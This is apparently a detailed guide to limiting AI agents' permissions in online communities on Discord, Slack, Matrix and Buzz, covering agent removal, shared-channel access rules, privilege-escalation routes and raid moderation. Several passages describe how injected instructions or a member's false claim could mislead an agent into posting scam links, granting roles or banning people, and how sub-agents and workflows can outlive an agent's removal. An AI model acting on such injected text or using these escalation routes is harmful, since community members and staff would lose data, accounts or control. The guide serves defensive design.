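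A visible label tells members that they are talking to a program, which may change what they tell it and how far they trust its answers. Other programs can also use the label. Two agents that reply to each other can fill a channel in minutes, so OpenClaw lets its agent accept 20 messages from another bot in 60 seconds and then imposes a 60-second pause. It identifies bots by their role in the relay's member records, not by display name, which anyone can choose. An agent with the ordinary "member" role would therefore avoid this limit.

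For the same reason, the platform should supply the label, as Discord does with its "APP" tag. TomWikiAssist's notice was voluntary, and another agent could leave it out. The Buzz app can use an operator's signed attestation to show who manages an agent, but it displays "owner unavailable" if there is no valid attestation. Relays don't have to check these attestations, according to *nipOA* (2026), a code library for them. A missing label on Buzz is therefore weak evidence that the member is a person.

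### Removing an agent

If the community has moved to Buzz and the summariser starts posting links to a site that steals passwords, staff should first shut off its account by removing its key from the relay's member list. If the danger is immediate, Block advises also ending the agent's active sessions, since preventing future logins may not be enough. The sponsor should stop the program on the machine where it runs. If the key may have leaked, stopping that copy isn't enough, because anyone who has the key can run another.

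The agent's channel memberships are recorded separately from the relay's list, as they were at admission. When an OpenClaw operator replaces a bot's key, they finish by removing the old key from both the rooms and the relay. If staff clear only the relay's list, restoring the key later might also restore its access to channels everyone has forgotten about. Removing the agent does not delete what it has already read and stored elsewhere.

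Scheduled jobs can outlast the account. Soapbox has a code-review agent that runs on a timer every four hours. A job like that would lose its access to Buzz along with its key, but it might go on using other services. A workflow stored on the relay is harder to spot. In the system that Block documented in April, the relay checks every 60 seconds for workflows that are due and starts them, even if the agent that created them isn't running. Staff should find and disable any workflows that the agent created or changed, rather than assume that they ended with its membership.

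Staff removing an agent also need to deal with its sub-agents, the other agents it started or recruited. Block describes using one powerful agent to direct many cheaper ones, and reports that agents recruited each other and split work into side channels without anyone scripting it. Sub-agents that use the parent's key lose access when the parent does, but those with their own keys are separate members and stay until somebody removes them. Staff can find these only if the admission records name the agent that created each one, as well as a human sponsor. Staff also need to check any channels the removed agent opened and any members it invited.

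Work that the agent handed to others may also continue after it is removed. Removing the agent would cancel any requests it had sent to an OpenClaw agent that were still in the queue, but not one that OpenClaw had already accepted.

Afterwards, staff should check the member list again and try to connect with the old key, even if Buzz reports success, because it can accept a role change that then has no effect. Copes explains that an "OK" from the relay means only that it has stored the request, and other parts of the system may not have processed it yet.

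How long all this takes depends on what the agent could do. If the summariser could only read and post in *papers*, staff would have one channel membership to remove and no workflows or sub-agents to look for.

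## Whose permissions apply when many people instruct one agent

The summariser takes no instructions from members, so its operator only has to decide what access its job requires. The helpdesk assistant is harder to limit. Any member can ask it a question, and everyone in the channel can read the answer. Members have different levels of access, and the assistant's account may have more access than most members do. When a newcomer asks about something only staff may see, the assistant could apply its own permissions, the newcomer's, or those of everyone in the channel.

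### Four rules for a shared agent

Let A be everything the agent's account can access, and U everything the requester (the person asking) can access. The symbol ∩ stands for an overlap, so A ∩ U is whatever both the agent and the requester can access. If n people can read the answer, M₁ is what the first of them can access, M₂ what the second can, and so on up to Mₙ. A community can then choose between four rules:

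- The agent rule lets the agent use everything in A, whoever asks.
- The requester rule limits the agent to A ∩ U.
- The audience rule limits the agent to A ∩ M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ, which is what the agent and every reader can access.
- The preset rule reduces A in advance to what the least-privileged member of the channel may see. The agent can then use all of A.

The requester normally reads the answer too, so the audience rule never allows more than the requester rule does. The audience rule often allows the same material as the preset rule, but it requires software to look up the readers' access for every answer. Under the preset rule, staff work out that access beforehand and have to do it again when the members or the documents change.

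A channel may not have a single least-privileged member. If one person can see only the budget and another only the programme, neither has less access than the other. The safe choice for an agent with preset permissions is to give it access only to what every member can access, which in this case excludes both documents.

### Three members and three documents

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are using an AI agent to plan the reading community's annual meeting in one channel. All three can open the programme. Ana and Ben can open the budget, and only Ana can open a file of complaints about speakers. The agent's account can open all three documents, unless staff have applied the preset rule. The table lists what the agent may use in an answer it posts in the channel.

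| Rule | Ana asks | Ben asks | Chloe asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Programme, budget, complaints | Programme, budget, complaints | Programme, budget, complaints |
| Requester | Programme, budget, complaints | Programme, budget | Programme |
| Audience | Programme | Programme | Programme |
| Preset | Programme | Programme | Programme |

Under the agent rule, Chloe can get the complaints by asking for them. The requester rule prevents that, but the agent's replies can still leak information to others who read them, and they can leak more when the requester has more access. If Ben asks what the speakers will cost, the agent may use the budget, and Chloe can read the figures in the reply. If Ana asks about a speaker, the reply may reveal the complaints to both Ben and Chloe.

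Ben is the only reader of a private message to him, so the requester and audience rules both allow the agent to include the programme and the budget. The requester rule is therefore enough for a private answer.

The audience rule adapts to changes in the channel. If Chloe leaves, the agent can start using the budget at once, while a preset agent has to wait for staff to change its access. But if Chloe rejoins a week later and can scroll back, she will see any budget figures the agent posted while she was away. The audience rule also requires software that can check what every reader may open in every system the agent uses, and one new member with very little access could leave the agent with almost nothing to use.

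### Slack's AI features follow the requester

A January 2026 article by Wing Security in The Hacker News describes how the agent rule can go wrong. A marketing team shares an agent with broad access to customer data. John, a new hire with limited access, asks it to analyse why customers leave, and it gives him sensitive details about particular customers that he couldn't have looked up himself. The log lists the request under the agent's name, not John's. The article doesn't name the company, and Wing sells monitoring for this problem, so the story is better read as an illustration than as a documented incident.

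The requester rule would have stopped John. According to Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025), its own AI features follow this rule. They can access only content the user already has permission to view, and Slack says they check permissions in real time, so if someone loses access to a document, their next query reflects the change. Slack also planned to check the user's permissions on every request through its MCP server, which connects outside AI apps and agents to Slack data.

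Developers of other Slack bots have to build this check themselves. PromptQL, a company whose own agent acts with each user's permissions, points out that Slack's scopes can't limit a bot to the channels that the requester belongs to. PromptQL also recommends keeping a bot's answer in a shared customer channel as a draft until a person approves it. Its main concern is false answers, but the reviewer could also consider who will read the message.

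The requester rule did not prevent the Slack AI leak of 2024, because the member who asked for the secret key was entitled to see it.

### Claude Tag gives each channel its own access

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that teams can add to Slack, as a beta for Team and Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude that works with everyone in a channel. Anyone there can give it a task by tagging it, and others can continue where that person left off.

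Claude Tag follows the agent rule, but A can differ from channel to channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), by Noah Zweben of the Claude Code team, explains that Claude has its own account in each system it uses, so in a channel it doesn't normally use anyone else's login. An administrator chooses the default tools and data for every channel in the workspace and can then change the settings for particular channels. For example, the engineering channel might get access to the company's code, while only one private channel gets access to customer records. Claude might have read-only access to a database in a general channel but also be able to write to it in the data team's private channel.

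Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity shared by all the public channels in a workspace. In an engineering channel, Claude can't open legal documents, even when a company lawyer asks, unless an administrator has granted it access to them there.

Zweben acknowledges that the reverse can also happen. If a channel's settings give Claude access to a code repository, a member who can't open the repository can ask Claude to read it. According to Anthropic, Claude can also summarise a document for someone whose own account can't open it. This is a confused deputy problem if the administrator meant the access for only some of the members, but not if the administrator knowingly gave it to the whole channel.

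Inviting someone to a channel can give them access to much more than its messages. Pluto Security, a security firm, writes in a guide to Claude Tag that "capability follows the channel rather than the person". An engineer who invites a colleague to discuss a bug may not realise that the colleague can now question Claude about the whole repository. Anthropic warns administrators to connect a dedicated account and never their personal login, because everyone in the channel can use whatever the connected account can reach.

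In a one-to-one direct message with someone who has connected a Claude account, Claude uses that person's own tools and credentials, and nobody else sees the answer. In a group direct message, Claude uses its own accounts, with the access that administrators set for the workspace. Anthropic doesn't let administrators set narrower access for a particular group.

### Anthropic's reasons for the channel model

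Zweben argues against having Claude act as the user, first because agents increasingly work alone, scheduling tasks and responding to events long after the person who asked has logged off. He also points out that when three engineers and a product manager debug together in a channel, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones. In June, he argued that a shared channel couldn't become a "side door" into private documents, because Claude didn't use anyone's personal credentials there.

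Scheduled tasks are a strong objection to the requester rule because they have no current requester. A task could use the permissions of whoever scheduled it, but that person may since have changed jobs or left. The debugging example is a less convincing defence of the agent rule. It shows that relying on one person's permissions is a mistake, but the audience rule avoids that mistake by using everyone's. The better arguments against the audience rule are that the lookups are difficult and the overlap in permissions may be too small to be useful.

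Zweben writes that teams get the most out of Claude Tag when they give it broad access from the start and reduce it later. He says each connected system makes the others more useful, because Claude can combine a conversation, a document and a database query in one answer. His claims draw on Anthropic's own use of the product, but he gives no figures comparing broad and narrow access. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers connecting more tools.

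Starting with broad access is the opposite of least privilege. In the same passage, however, Zweben advises administrators to start with a baseline in a few channels, read the log and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". He also mentions that they can match a channel's settings to its least-privileged member, which is the preset rule. This avoids the repository problem but gives up some of the combined answers that Zweben values.

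### The planned requester check and personal connectors

In June, Anthropic said it planned to add user-level checks for organizations with complex clearance structures. Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it, which is A ∩ U. The check doesn't appear to have shipped. In early December 2026, Anthropic's documentation still stated that "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked," and Anthropic's product posts between 12 November and 2 December didn't announce the check. If it ships, it will keep Chloe from getting the budget by asking Claude, but she could still read the answer when Ben asks.

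Anthropic has since let Claude use the requester's personal connectors, which are links to tools such as a calendar or a document store, for a task in a shared channel. A blogger named Sébastien dates this change to 24 September 2026 in his notes on the product, *Claude Tag*. In Anthropic's example, Priya asks Claude to compare her plan with the work her team has finished. Claude reads the finished work through the channel's access and the plan through Priya's. Its answer can therefore draw on anything that either the channel or Priya can access, written A ∪ U.

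Claude is designed to ask Priya for approval before it uses her connectors, although she can save her choice for future tasks. Claude can't use them for other people's requests in the thread. Priya can choose to review every result before it appears. Otherwise, Claude posts results directly unless an automatic check flags something sensitive, such as a secret key or medical information. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't test whether the other people in the channel have the same access as Priya.

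That is the same leak as in Ben's question about the budget, and preventing it is largely up to Priya. Sébastien contrasts the feature with Anthropic's June argument about side doors, which depended on keeping personal credentials out of shared channels.

### Memory that belongs to a channel

An agent that takes notes can leak a document's contents without reopening it. Suppose Ana and Ben discuss the budget with the agent in a private channel, and the agent saves the total. If it keeps one memory for the whole community, it could later give Chloe the total in a public channel, even though it can't open the budget from there.

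Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a memory organized by channel rather than by person. Public channels share one memory, so a decision that Claude records in one is available in the others. Each private channel has a separate store. When Claude works in a private channel, it can read the shared memory but saves only to that channel's store, so its memory doesn't carry private information into public channels. If someone makes a private channel public, new sessions there no longer read the notes that Claude saved while the channel was private.

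Everyone in a channel can read and change the notes Claude saves there. Someone who joins a private channel today can ask what Claude saved last month. A member could also plant a false note that affects later answers, though Sébastien sees the notes' visibility as a safeguard because other members can spot a bad note and undo it.

### Stricter limits when guests are present

Anthropic applies a rough version of the audience rule to outsiders. By default, Claude doesn't answer in a channel that includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor. An administrator can choose a "Channel only" setting that lets Claude answer, but without the tools, repositories and memory it would get from the wider workspace if no guest were present. Claude keeps any that an administrator attached directly to the channel, and guests can use those through Claude.

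In a channel with a guest, Claude never searches the workspace or reads other channels, whatever the setting. Anthropic says this is because the results could include content the guest can't see. Under "Channel only", if a guest joins during a conversation, Claude restarts the conversation with the reduced access when a workspace member next sends a message.

Checking for guests is much simpler than comparing every reader's permissions, but it wouldn't keep the budget from Chloe, because she is a full member. On the Enterprise plan, an organization can also restrict which members may ask Claude for things, but members without permission can still read its replies in their channels.

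### The preset rule suits an open community

In a company, the person who reads a repository through Claude is usually a colleague. Anyone can join the reading community, so the audience for *papers* includes strangers and people who may join next year and scroll back. The only material all of these readers can see is what a newcomer can see. Applying the audience rule would give this same result for every answer, so there is little point in calculating it each time.

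The preset rule is the best fit. Staff should limit a public agent to what a newly joined member with no extra roles can access, so that its answers can't reveal staff documents even when a volunteer asks in public.

The helpdesk assistant would therefore lose access to the staff channel. Staff could test this by joining with a new account and comparing what that account can see with what the assistant can retrieve, including from its memory and connected services. They would need to repeat the test after restricting a public document or opening a private channel to everyone. Anthropic similarly advises administrators to check Claude's tools and memory before they share a channel with another company.

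Some questions can't be answered from public material. A member who asks about their own records should get the reply in a private message, under the requester rule. For their private work, the staff can have a separate agent that has its own account and memory and operates only in the staff channel. This agent shouldn't take questions from the public assistant, because that would give the assistant access to the staff channel again.

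## Permissions to act, and suitable sets for common roles

Limiting a public agent to what a newcomer can see keeps it from revealing staff documents, but it doesn't limit what the agent can delete or whom it can ban. Separate permissions control those actions, and platforms divide them differently. When a single permission covers more actions, an agent that needs only one of them gets more access than its job requires.

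### Discord's permission flags

The summariser needs three of the 52 permissions Discord lists: View Channel, Send Messages and Read Message History. Discord requires Read Message History for replies to earlier messages.

| Permission | Value |
|---|---|
| View Channel | 1,024 |
| Send Messages | 2,048 |
| Read Message History | 65,536 |
| **Sum of the three** | **68,608** |
| Administrator | 8 |

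The sum, 68,608, covers only three permissions, while Administrator, whose value is 8, grants every permission in every channel. An operator therefore can't judge a bot's power by the size of the number in its invitation link. The operator can check for Administrator by dividing the number by 8 and dropping any remainder. If the result is odd, the number includes Administrator. For example, 68,608 gives 8,576, which is even, but adding Administrator makes it 68,616, which gives 8,577.

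Some flags cover less than their names suggest. Send Messages doesn't apply in threads (side conversations that branch off a channel), which have their own permission, Send Messages in Threads. If staff deny the summariser Send Messages in *general* but *@everyone* has the thread permission, the summariser can still post in that channel's threads. Denying View Channel also used to leave a channel's name and other details visible to bots. Discord set 16 November 2026 as the date to start hiding them.

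Other permission flags allow more than a job requires. *Build an AI Discord Moderation Bot* (Grudzień, 2026) explains how to give an AI agent seven moderation actions using software from Quickchat, which sells such agents. The actions include bans, timeouts (which stop a member from posting for a set period) and slowmode (which limits how often each member can post in a channel). The guide's invitation link requests permissions with the value 1,409,017,777,174, which Grudzień calls least-privilege for exactly these seven actions.

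The number matches the listed flags, which don't include Administrator. But Discord has no flag for slowmode alone, so the agent needs Manage Channels to set it, and that flag also lets the agent delete channels. Quickchat's software limits the agent to the seven actions, but anyone who obtained the bot's token could do everything the flags allow.

### Slack scopes and Matrix power levels

Slack names most scopes after a kind of data and an action, as in *channels:history*. To post, the summariser would need *chat:write*, which Slack's *legacy oauth scopes* recommends in place of the old "post" scope. According to Salesforce's *Permission Scopes*, a Slack bot can post only in channels where it is a member. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* removes that restriction, so the operator should leave it out. The summariser's membership in *papers* then determines both where it can read and where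 it can post.

Slack's scopes can still combine very different actions. Tightknit's *Slack Scopes & Permissions*, which gives a reason for every scope its community app requests, lists *channels:manage* as necessary for administrators to create public channels from Tightknit. Informatica's *Scopes in Slack* lists the same scope for archiving channels. For adding members or approving invitation requests, it lists scopes for user tokens and marks the bot column "Not applicable". An agent doing this work would therefore need a person's token, which has the same problems as a borrowed login.

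Matrix, an open chat protocol, gives every member of a room a single number called a power level, and each action requires a minimum level. The developer turt2live lists a default of 50 for kicking members, deleting other people's messages and notifying the whole room. If staff raise an announcer to 50 so it can notify everyone, it can also kick members, unless they change the thresholds.

Matrix is stricter about passing power on. Matrix's *Room Version 12* prevents users from granting a level above their own, and from kicking or banning anyone whose level is equal to or above theirs. An agent with permission to change levels could still raise another account to its own level, but it couldn't undo the promotion because the accounts would then be equal. A room's creator has an infinitely high level that nobody can lower, so a person should create the rooms, even if an agent does the rest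 of the setup.

### Which actions staff can undo

The number of permissions an agent has matters less than the harm a mistake with each one would do. The table groups some of Discord's permissions by their effect.

| Effect | Action | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Time out a member | Moderate Members |
| Reversible | Pin or unpin a message | Pin Messages |
| Hard to reverse | Delete other people's messages | Manage Messages |
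| Hard to reverse | Ban a member | Ban Members |
| Hard to reverse | Notify everyone in a channel | Mention Everyone |
| Creates further permission | Give out or edit roles | Manage Roles |
| Creates further permission | Create a webhook | Manage Webhooks |
| Creates further permission | Add another bot | Manage Server |

On some forums, a moderator can hide a post and restore it later. Discord has no flag for hiding someone else's message, so a moderation agent there needs permission to delete messages. Discord warns server owners that it can't restore anything a malicious bot deletes, and a bot's accidental deletions would be just as permanent. One request can delete up to 100 messages, according to the discord-api-types developer documentation page *RESTPostAPIChannelMessagesBulkDeleteJSONBody*.

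Staff can lift a ban, but they may not be able to undo all its effects. Grudzień notes that a ban request can also delete the member's messages from the past seven days. Lifting the ban doesn't restore the messages, and the member may not want to return. Deleting a post also doesn't recall its notification, which may already have reached 2,000 phones.

Servers can require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, for sensitive permissions. Discord applies this to eleven permissions, including all the "Manage" permissions in the table, but not to Mention Everyone. For a bot, the requirement applies to its owner's account. It makes that login harder to steal, but it doesn't help if someone misleads the agent.

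### How a narrow grant becomes a wide one

Suppose the community has a newcomer helper, an agent that answers questions in a welcome channel. Staff give it the Manage Roles permission so it can assign a *Reader* role to people who have read the rules. It can't ban anyone or see the staff channel. The server's roles, from highest to lowest, are *Admin*, *Helper*, *Moderator* and *Reader*.

A new member tells the helper that he has just joined the volunteers and needs the *Moderator* role. If the helper assigns it on his word alone, he can ban people and read the staff channel, although the helper could do neither. Discord allows this because a bot with the Manage Roles permission can assign any role below its own highest one. When a bot edits a role, it can add only permissions it already has, but Discord states no such limit for assigning an existing role.

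Moving *Helper* below *Moderator* closes this route. Keywords Studios' *10 most common discord security risks and how to avoid them* recommends this order, with administrators at the top, then moderators, then bots. Grudzień tells readers to drag the bot's role "near the top" because a bot can't act on members or roles above it. Keywords Studios' order is safer, and a bot below the human moderators can still act on ordinary members. Staff should also watch for later changes to the order, since moving a role up can give a bot more power without changing its permissions. In October 2026, Discord added an audit log event for reordering roles, so staff can check who moved them.

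Even in the lower position, the helper could edit *Reader* and give that role the helper's own permissions, including Manage Roles. Everyone with the *Reader* role would then have those permissions.

Channel overwrites offer another route. A bot with Manage Roles can normally use overwrites to allow or deny only permissions it already has. Discord lifts that restriction if an overwrite in the channel gives the bot Manage Roles there. This permission appears in the Discord app as "Manage Permissions", and staff may think it's harmless because it applies to one channel. In the staff channel, it could let the agent open the discussion to everyone. Role order may not prevent this. According to discord.js' *permissions extended*, an older programming guide, a bot can change overwrites even for roles above its own.

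The Manage Webhooks permission lets an agent create new credentials. A webhook is an address that outside programs can use to post in a channel. According to Discord's *Webhook Resource*, creating one produces a token, and anyone with the token can post without a bot account or login. Each message can have a different name and picture, so a stranger with the token could post as "Community staff". An account with Manage Webhooks can also move the webhook to another channel. If a misled agent creates a webhook and reveals its token, removing the agent's account may not stop the posts.

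Installing an app or inviting another agent can have the same effect, because the new account has its own permissions. If the new account can read the staff channel, the first agent can question it, as the summariser did with the helpdesk assistant.

To find out how far a grant extends, staff can list the agent's permissions and add any it could give to itself or another account. They then add any that account could grant, and repeat until nothing new appears. Saltzer and Schroeder ask the same question about O'Hara and file X. If the list keeps growing, staff should remove the agent's permission that makes it grow.

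### Posting rate, mentions and links

An agent that may post once an hour can do much less harm than one that may post every second, even if the platform gives both the same permission. An owner who gives an agent permission to post should therefore also decide how often it may do so.

Platform limits are too loose for this purpose. Discord's *Rate Limits* sets an overall limit of 50 requests a second for a bot, with separate limits for many kinds of request, to prevent spam, abuse and overload. At the overall limit, a bot could make one request for each of the 2,000 members in 40 seconds, although the separate limits would probably slow it down. Slowmode won't help, because Discord exempts bots from it.

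The operator has to set a stricter limit in the software that passes the agent's requests to Discord. If *papers* never gets more than eight papers an hour, the summariser could have a limit of ten posts an hour. A misled summariser could then post at most 80 times while its operator slept for eight hours. For deletions, the limit should count messages rather than requests, since one request can remove 100 messages.

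Withholding Mention Everyone stops an agent from using *@everyone* and *@here* to notify a whole channel, but the agent can still notify people by name. Discord lets the sending program list whom a message may notify, up to 100 users and 100 roles, according to discord-api-types' *APIAllowedMentions*. The operator's software should fill in this list rather than the model, because a misled model could fill it with strangers. The summariser's list should be empty, and the newcomer helper's should contain only the person it is answering.

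Links are harder to control with Discord's own settings. The Embed Links permission only determines whether links get a preview, so an agent without it can still post a web address. The operator's software should remove links or check them against a list of exact approved addresses. Approving a whole site is riskier, because strangers may be able to publish pages there.

### Suitable permissions for five roles

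The table uses Discord's names for permissions. Some entries are narrower than any Discord flag, so the operator's software has to enforce them.

| Role | Should hold | Should not hold | What a person must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Reading *papers* and its history; one reply per paper, within an hourly limit | Mentions, links and attachments; access to other channels; power over members or their posts | Any post outside the usual format |
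| Newcomer helper | Reading and replying in the welcome channel; notifying the person it answers | Manage Roles; creating invitations; starting private conversations | Any role that newcomers can't choose for themselves |
| Announcer | Posting in the announcements channel; notifying members who opted in | Reading members' messages; Mention Everyone; Manage Webhooks | The exact text, links and mentions of every post |
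| Moderator | Reading public channels; timeouts of up to 12 hours; deleting single messages after saving a copy; reporting to staff | Kick Members and Ban Members; bulk deletion; Manage Roles, Manage Channels and Manage Server | Kicks, bans, bulk deletions and longer timeouts |
| Administrator's assistant | Reading staff requests and the settings they concern; drafting changes in the staff channel | Administrator; permissions that create permissions; the owner's login or keys | Every change, which a person then makes |

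No role should hold the secrets described in "Owner keys, tokens and other secrets".

**Summariser.** The summariser doesn't need permission to post links. The post above its summary already links to the paper, and it can give the titles of related papers so that readers can search for them. This is slightly inconvenient for members, but it prevents an injected instruction from making the summariser show 2,000 people a clickable link to a scam site.

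**Newcomer helper.** This agent doesn't need Manage Roles. The best reason to grant it is to let the agent assign the *Reader* role, but Discord can let members pick certain roles themselves when they join, so the helper only has to tell them where to click. A volunteer can assign roles that carry more access.

Private messages would let newcomers ask basic questions without doing so in public. The helper can answer a member who writes to it first, but it shouldn't start the conversation. Discord tells members to disregard bots that message them with offers or ask them to click on something. Newcomers would find that advice harder to follow if the community's own helper regularly messaged them first.

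**Announcer.** An announcer can do without Mention Everyone, even though its purpose is to reach everyone. An opt-in *News* role would let the agent notify members who want announcements. In an emergency, a volunteer can notify everyone themselves.

The announcer works from staff drafts, so it doesn't need to read members' messages. Denying it that access keeps out most untrusted text, though a draft may still contain something that a volunteer pasted from elsewhere. After a volunteer approves an announcement, the software should post that exact text, because the approval wouldn't cover any changes the model made afterwards.

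**Moderator.** Deletion is the most difficult permission in the table to set. The agent needs Manage Messages to remove a phishing link while volunteers are asleep, but the same permission would let it erase months of discussion. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent delete one message at a time, up to an hourly limit, with a copy of each saved. If the agent was wrong, a volunteer can repost the text, though not as the original author's message.

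Kicking is a poor fit for an automatic moderator, even though it seems mild. The person can rejoin with a new invitation, so a determined spammer will come straight back, while a confused newcomer may stay away. A timeout stops the spam and lets an innocent newcomer resume posting when it ends.

The confirmation also has to happen outside the model. Grudzień's guide instructs the agent to ask before it kicks or bans anyone, but he doesn't rely on this. Quickchat separately checks whether the person giving the order is a server administrator and blocks the action if not. This stops an ordinary member from talking the agent into a ban. It may not stop an injection while an administrator is using the agent. If she asks it to assess a message that contains hidden instructions, the resulting order appears to come from her and passes the check. A separate confirmation that names the action and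 the person affected would give her a chance to notice.

Grudzień counts only kicks and bans as destructive, although his agent can also assign roles. An owner who follows the guide should require the administrator check for role assignment too, for the reasons the newcomer helper illustrates.

**Administrator's assistant.** This assistant can be useful without permission to change settings. It can work out which permission overwrite is hiding a channel, or draft a new set of roles for a volunteer to apply. Most of the work is in getting these details right. Applying the change usually takes a few clicks, and the volunteer can inspect the result before saving it. This is less convenient than letting the assistant change settings itself, and staff may wonder why they have an assistant that can't.

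Security Alliance, a security non-profit, observes that bots often require Administrator "with no flexibility". For those bots, it recommends checking the audit log frequently or setting up alerts. It also recommends that no more than two or three people have Administrator. Alerts let staff respond sooner, but the agent may already have deleted something that Discord can't restore. The community should look for an assistant that works without Administrator, even if it has fewer features.

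### Can a moderation agent wait during a raid?

In a raid, many accounts join a community together and flood it with messages. Suppose 100 accounts join the reading community at three in the morning and each posts a scam link every five seconds. That makes 1,200 messages a minute, so if a volunteer takes ten minutes to wake up and respond, there will be 12,000. Even a volunteer who was already awake would need more than eight minutes to confirm 100 bans at five seconds each, and would probably stop reading the names well before the end.

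These figures support letting the agent ban raiders immediately. Members could lose money or accounts while it waits, and a moderator that can't respond to the worst attacks isn't much use.

But the agent is also easiest to mislead during a raid, because the attackers are writing most of what it reads. They might copy the style of ordinary members or post fake evidence that a volunteer organised the raid. A sudden crowd may also be innocent. For example, a researcher with a large following could recommend the community and bring in 100 people who all post the same link.

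Suppose 200 ordinary members are active during the raid and the agent mistakes 3% of them for raiders. It would ban six people and might delete a week of their messages. If it used timeouts instead, they would be unable to post until a volunteer reviewed the list.

The agent has to silence raiders within seconds, but banning them can wait. A twelve-hour timeout gives the volunteers time to wake up, and Discord allows timeouts of up to 28 days. During a timeout, members can only view channels and read message history. The agent can delete the scam links one by one and save copies, but its hourly deletion limit must be high enough for a raid.

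Staff can use role order to protect established members. They create a role called *Regular*, with no extra permissions, place it above the agent's role and give it to people who have been in the community for a month. Discord will then block the agent from timing out or banning them. Role order doesn't restrict message deletion, so the software should also stop the agent from deleting posts by regulars.

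Timeouts don't stop more raiders from joining. Discord can pause invitations for up to 24 hours, according to the *ModifyGuildIncidentActions* documentation for Discordeno, a programming library. The pause ends by itself, but starting it requires Manage Server, which is far too broad for the agent. A small script could hold that permission instead and do nothing except pause invitations for an hour when more than 30 accounts join within a minute.

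The script needs no language model and reads no messages, so nobody can use a message to trigger it. Attackers could still trigger it by joining in large numbers, which would keep genuine newcomers out for an hour. Discord also has a built-in filter, AutoMod. Discord's *Privileged Intents Requirements* says that duplicating AutoMod generally isn't a good enough reason for a bot to read every message. The AI agent is more useful against raiders who vary their wording to get past such filters.

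Timeouts may still be too weak for some communities, because raiders can still read the channels. This matters little in *papers*, which anyone can join. In a support group for people escaping abuse, leaving 100 hostile accounts in the channels overnight could put members in danger. Such a group has good reason to let its agent ban people during a raid. The agent should be able to ban only accounts that joined within the past hour, it should not be able to delete their messages, and its permission to ban should end with the raid ("Temporary permissions and enforcement outside the model").

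## Owner keys, tokens and other secrets

Role permissions restrict an agent only when its requests go through the platform's permission check. Anyone with the community owner's login passes every check, and anyone with the key to the platform's database can bypass the checks. An owner who has limited the summariser to three narrow permissions can therefore undo those limits by leaving either credential where the summariser can read it.

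### Secrets that carry the owner's control

An owner key is the secret key or login that gives its holder the owner's full control of the community. Other secrets can give the same control indirectly. For example, anyone who can read the owner's recovery email can ask the platform to reset the owner's password. The table is for a community with its own web address and server.

| Secret | What its holder could do | Can the community undo the loss? |
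|---|---|---|
| Owner's login | Delete the community, transfer it or appoint administrators | The platform may return the account, but perhaps not what the thief deleted |
| Owner's secret key on Nostr | Sign anything as the owner | No, because nobody can reset the key |
| Recovery email | Reset the owner's password and take over the login | Usually, if the email provider returns the mailbox before the thief uses it |
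| Domain account | Send members to a copy of the site; receive email sent to the domain | The domain company may return the name, but the thief keeps any passwords members typed |
| Hosting account | Copy or delete the server and any backups kept there | Deletion, if there is a backup elsewhere; copying, never |
| Billing account | Run up charges, or stop paying until the host closes the service | Usually, if someone notices in time |
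| Database key | Read or change records without going through the platform | Changes, from a backup; copying, never |

The domain is especially important for a Buzz community. According to Buzz's introduction on GitHub, the web address determines which community a member reaches. Someone who controls the domain could send members to another server and collect whatever they post there.

An owner can also lose this kind of control without anyone stealing a secret. OpenClaw's developer gave up the project's old name, Clawdbot, about ten seconds before he claimed the new names. BeyondMachines reports that scammers took the old X account name and GitHub organization in that gap and promoted a fake cryptocurrency to tens of thousands of followers. The cryptocurrency's market value peaked at $16 million. A community that lets its domain expire takes a similar risk.

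### Resetting a bot token and losing a Nostr key

If the summariser's Discord token leaks, its operator can generate a new one. The old token stops working, and the summariser keeps its account, name and roles. This is possible because the token only gives access to the account, and a new token can do the same.

On Nostr, the protocol behind Buzz, the key pair is the account. Software calculates the public key from the secret key, so a new secret key means a new identity. If the owner loses the only copy of the secret key, no company can restore it. Buzz can transfer an identity to another device through an encrypted exchange, but only from a device that still has the key. A thief who copies the key can sign messages with valid signatures, so the relay can't distinguish them from the owner's.

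An agent's Nostr key can't be reset either, but replacing it is much less disruptive. Staff remove the old key from Buzz's member list and admit the agent with a new one. Because Buzz gives agents their own keys, the operator's identity doesn't change.

Replacing a community owner's key after it is stolen is harder, because the thief may remove the staff who would respond. If the community hosts its own relay, someone with access to the hosting account might be able to install a new owner key in the relay's records. That would recover the community, but the thief could still use the old identity on other relays.

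### The argument against giving an agent an owner key

A misled agent with an owner key could affect the whole community. Staff would usually respond by removing the agent, but it could remove them first. Anyone who obtained a copy of the key through the agent could also keep using it after the operator had fixed the agent.

Giving an agent the owner key saves little work, because few jobs require it. Suppose those jobs take a person an hour a year. With the invented 5% annual chance of failure used earlier, handing over the key to save that hour would make sense only if rebuilding the community would take less than 20 hours (1 ÷ 0.05). Rebuilding a community of 2,000 people would take far longer, if it were possible at all.

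The hardest objection concerns an agent whose job is to run the whole community. Buzz's introduction on GitHub encourages people to "let an agent run the workspace, not just talk in it". Such an agent might have to create channels at night, restart a failed server and pay the hosting bill. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher quoted in *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), argues more generally that the whole value of an agent lies in breaking the limits that least privilege places on ordinary applications. If he is right, an agent would need the owner's access to do the owner's work.

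Delegation lets an agent run a community without owning it. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a delegator as someone who holds authority and grants a narrower part of it to the next party in a chain. The chain starts with a person or an organization. The community owner can let the agent's own account create channels and admit members. Many hosting companies can issue a separate login that can restart a server but not delete it, and a payment card with a monthly limit can cover the bill. The owner can revoke each of these grants.

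An agent with delegated permissions can still do serious harm. If it can delete any channel, it could delete all of them, which would be almost as bad as deleting the community. The owner could then remove the agent to prevent further loss and appoint people to rebuild. O'Reilly's point is therefore still a good reason to delegate few permissions, even when the owner key is safe.

If an owner dies or disappears, a second trusted person with a sealed copy of the key can keep the community going. An agent with the key could also do this, but strangers can send an agent instructions.

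### How an operator signs an attestation in Buzz

Buzz can record a delegation as an attestation, a statement signed with one key that authorizes another key. The format is NIP-OA (Owner Attestation), a Nostr specification. The "owner" is the agent's operator, not the community owner.

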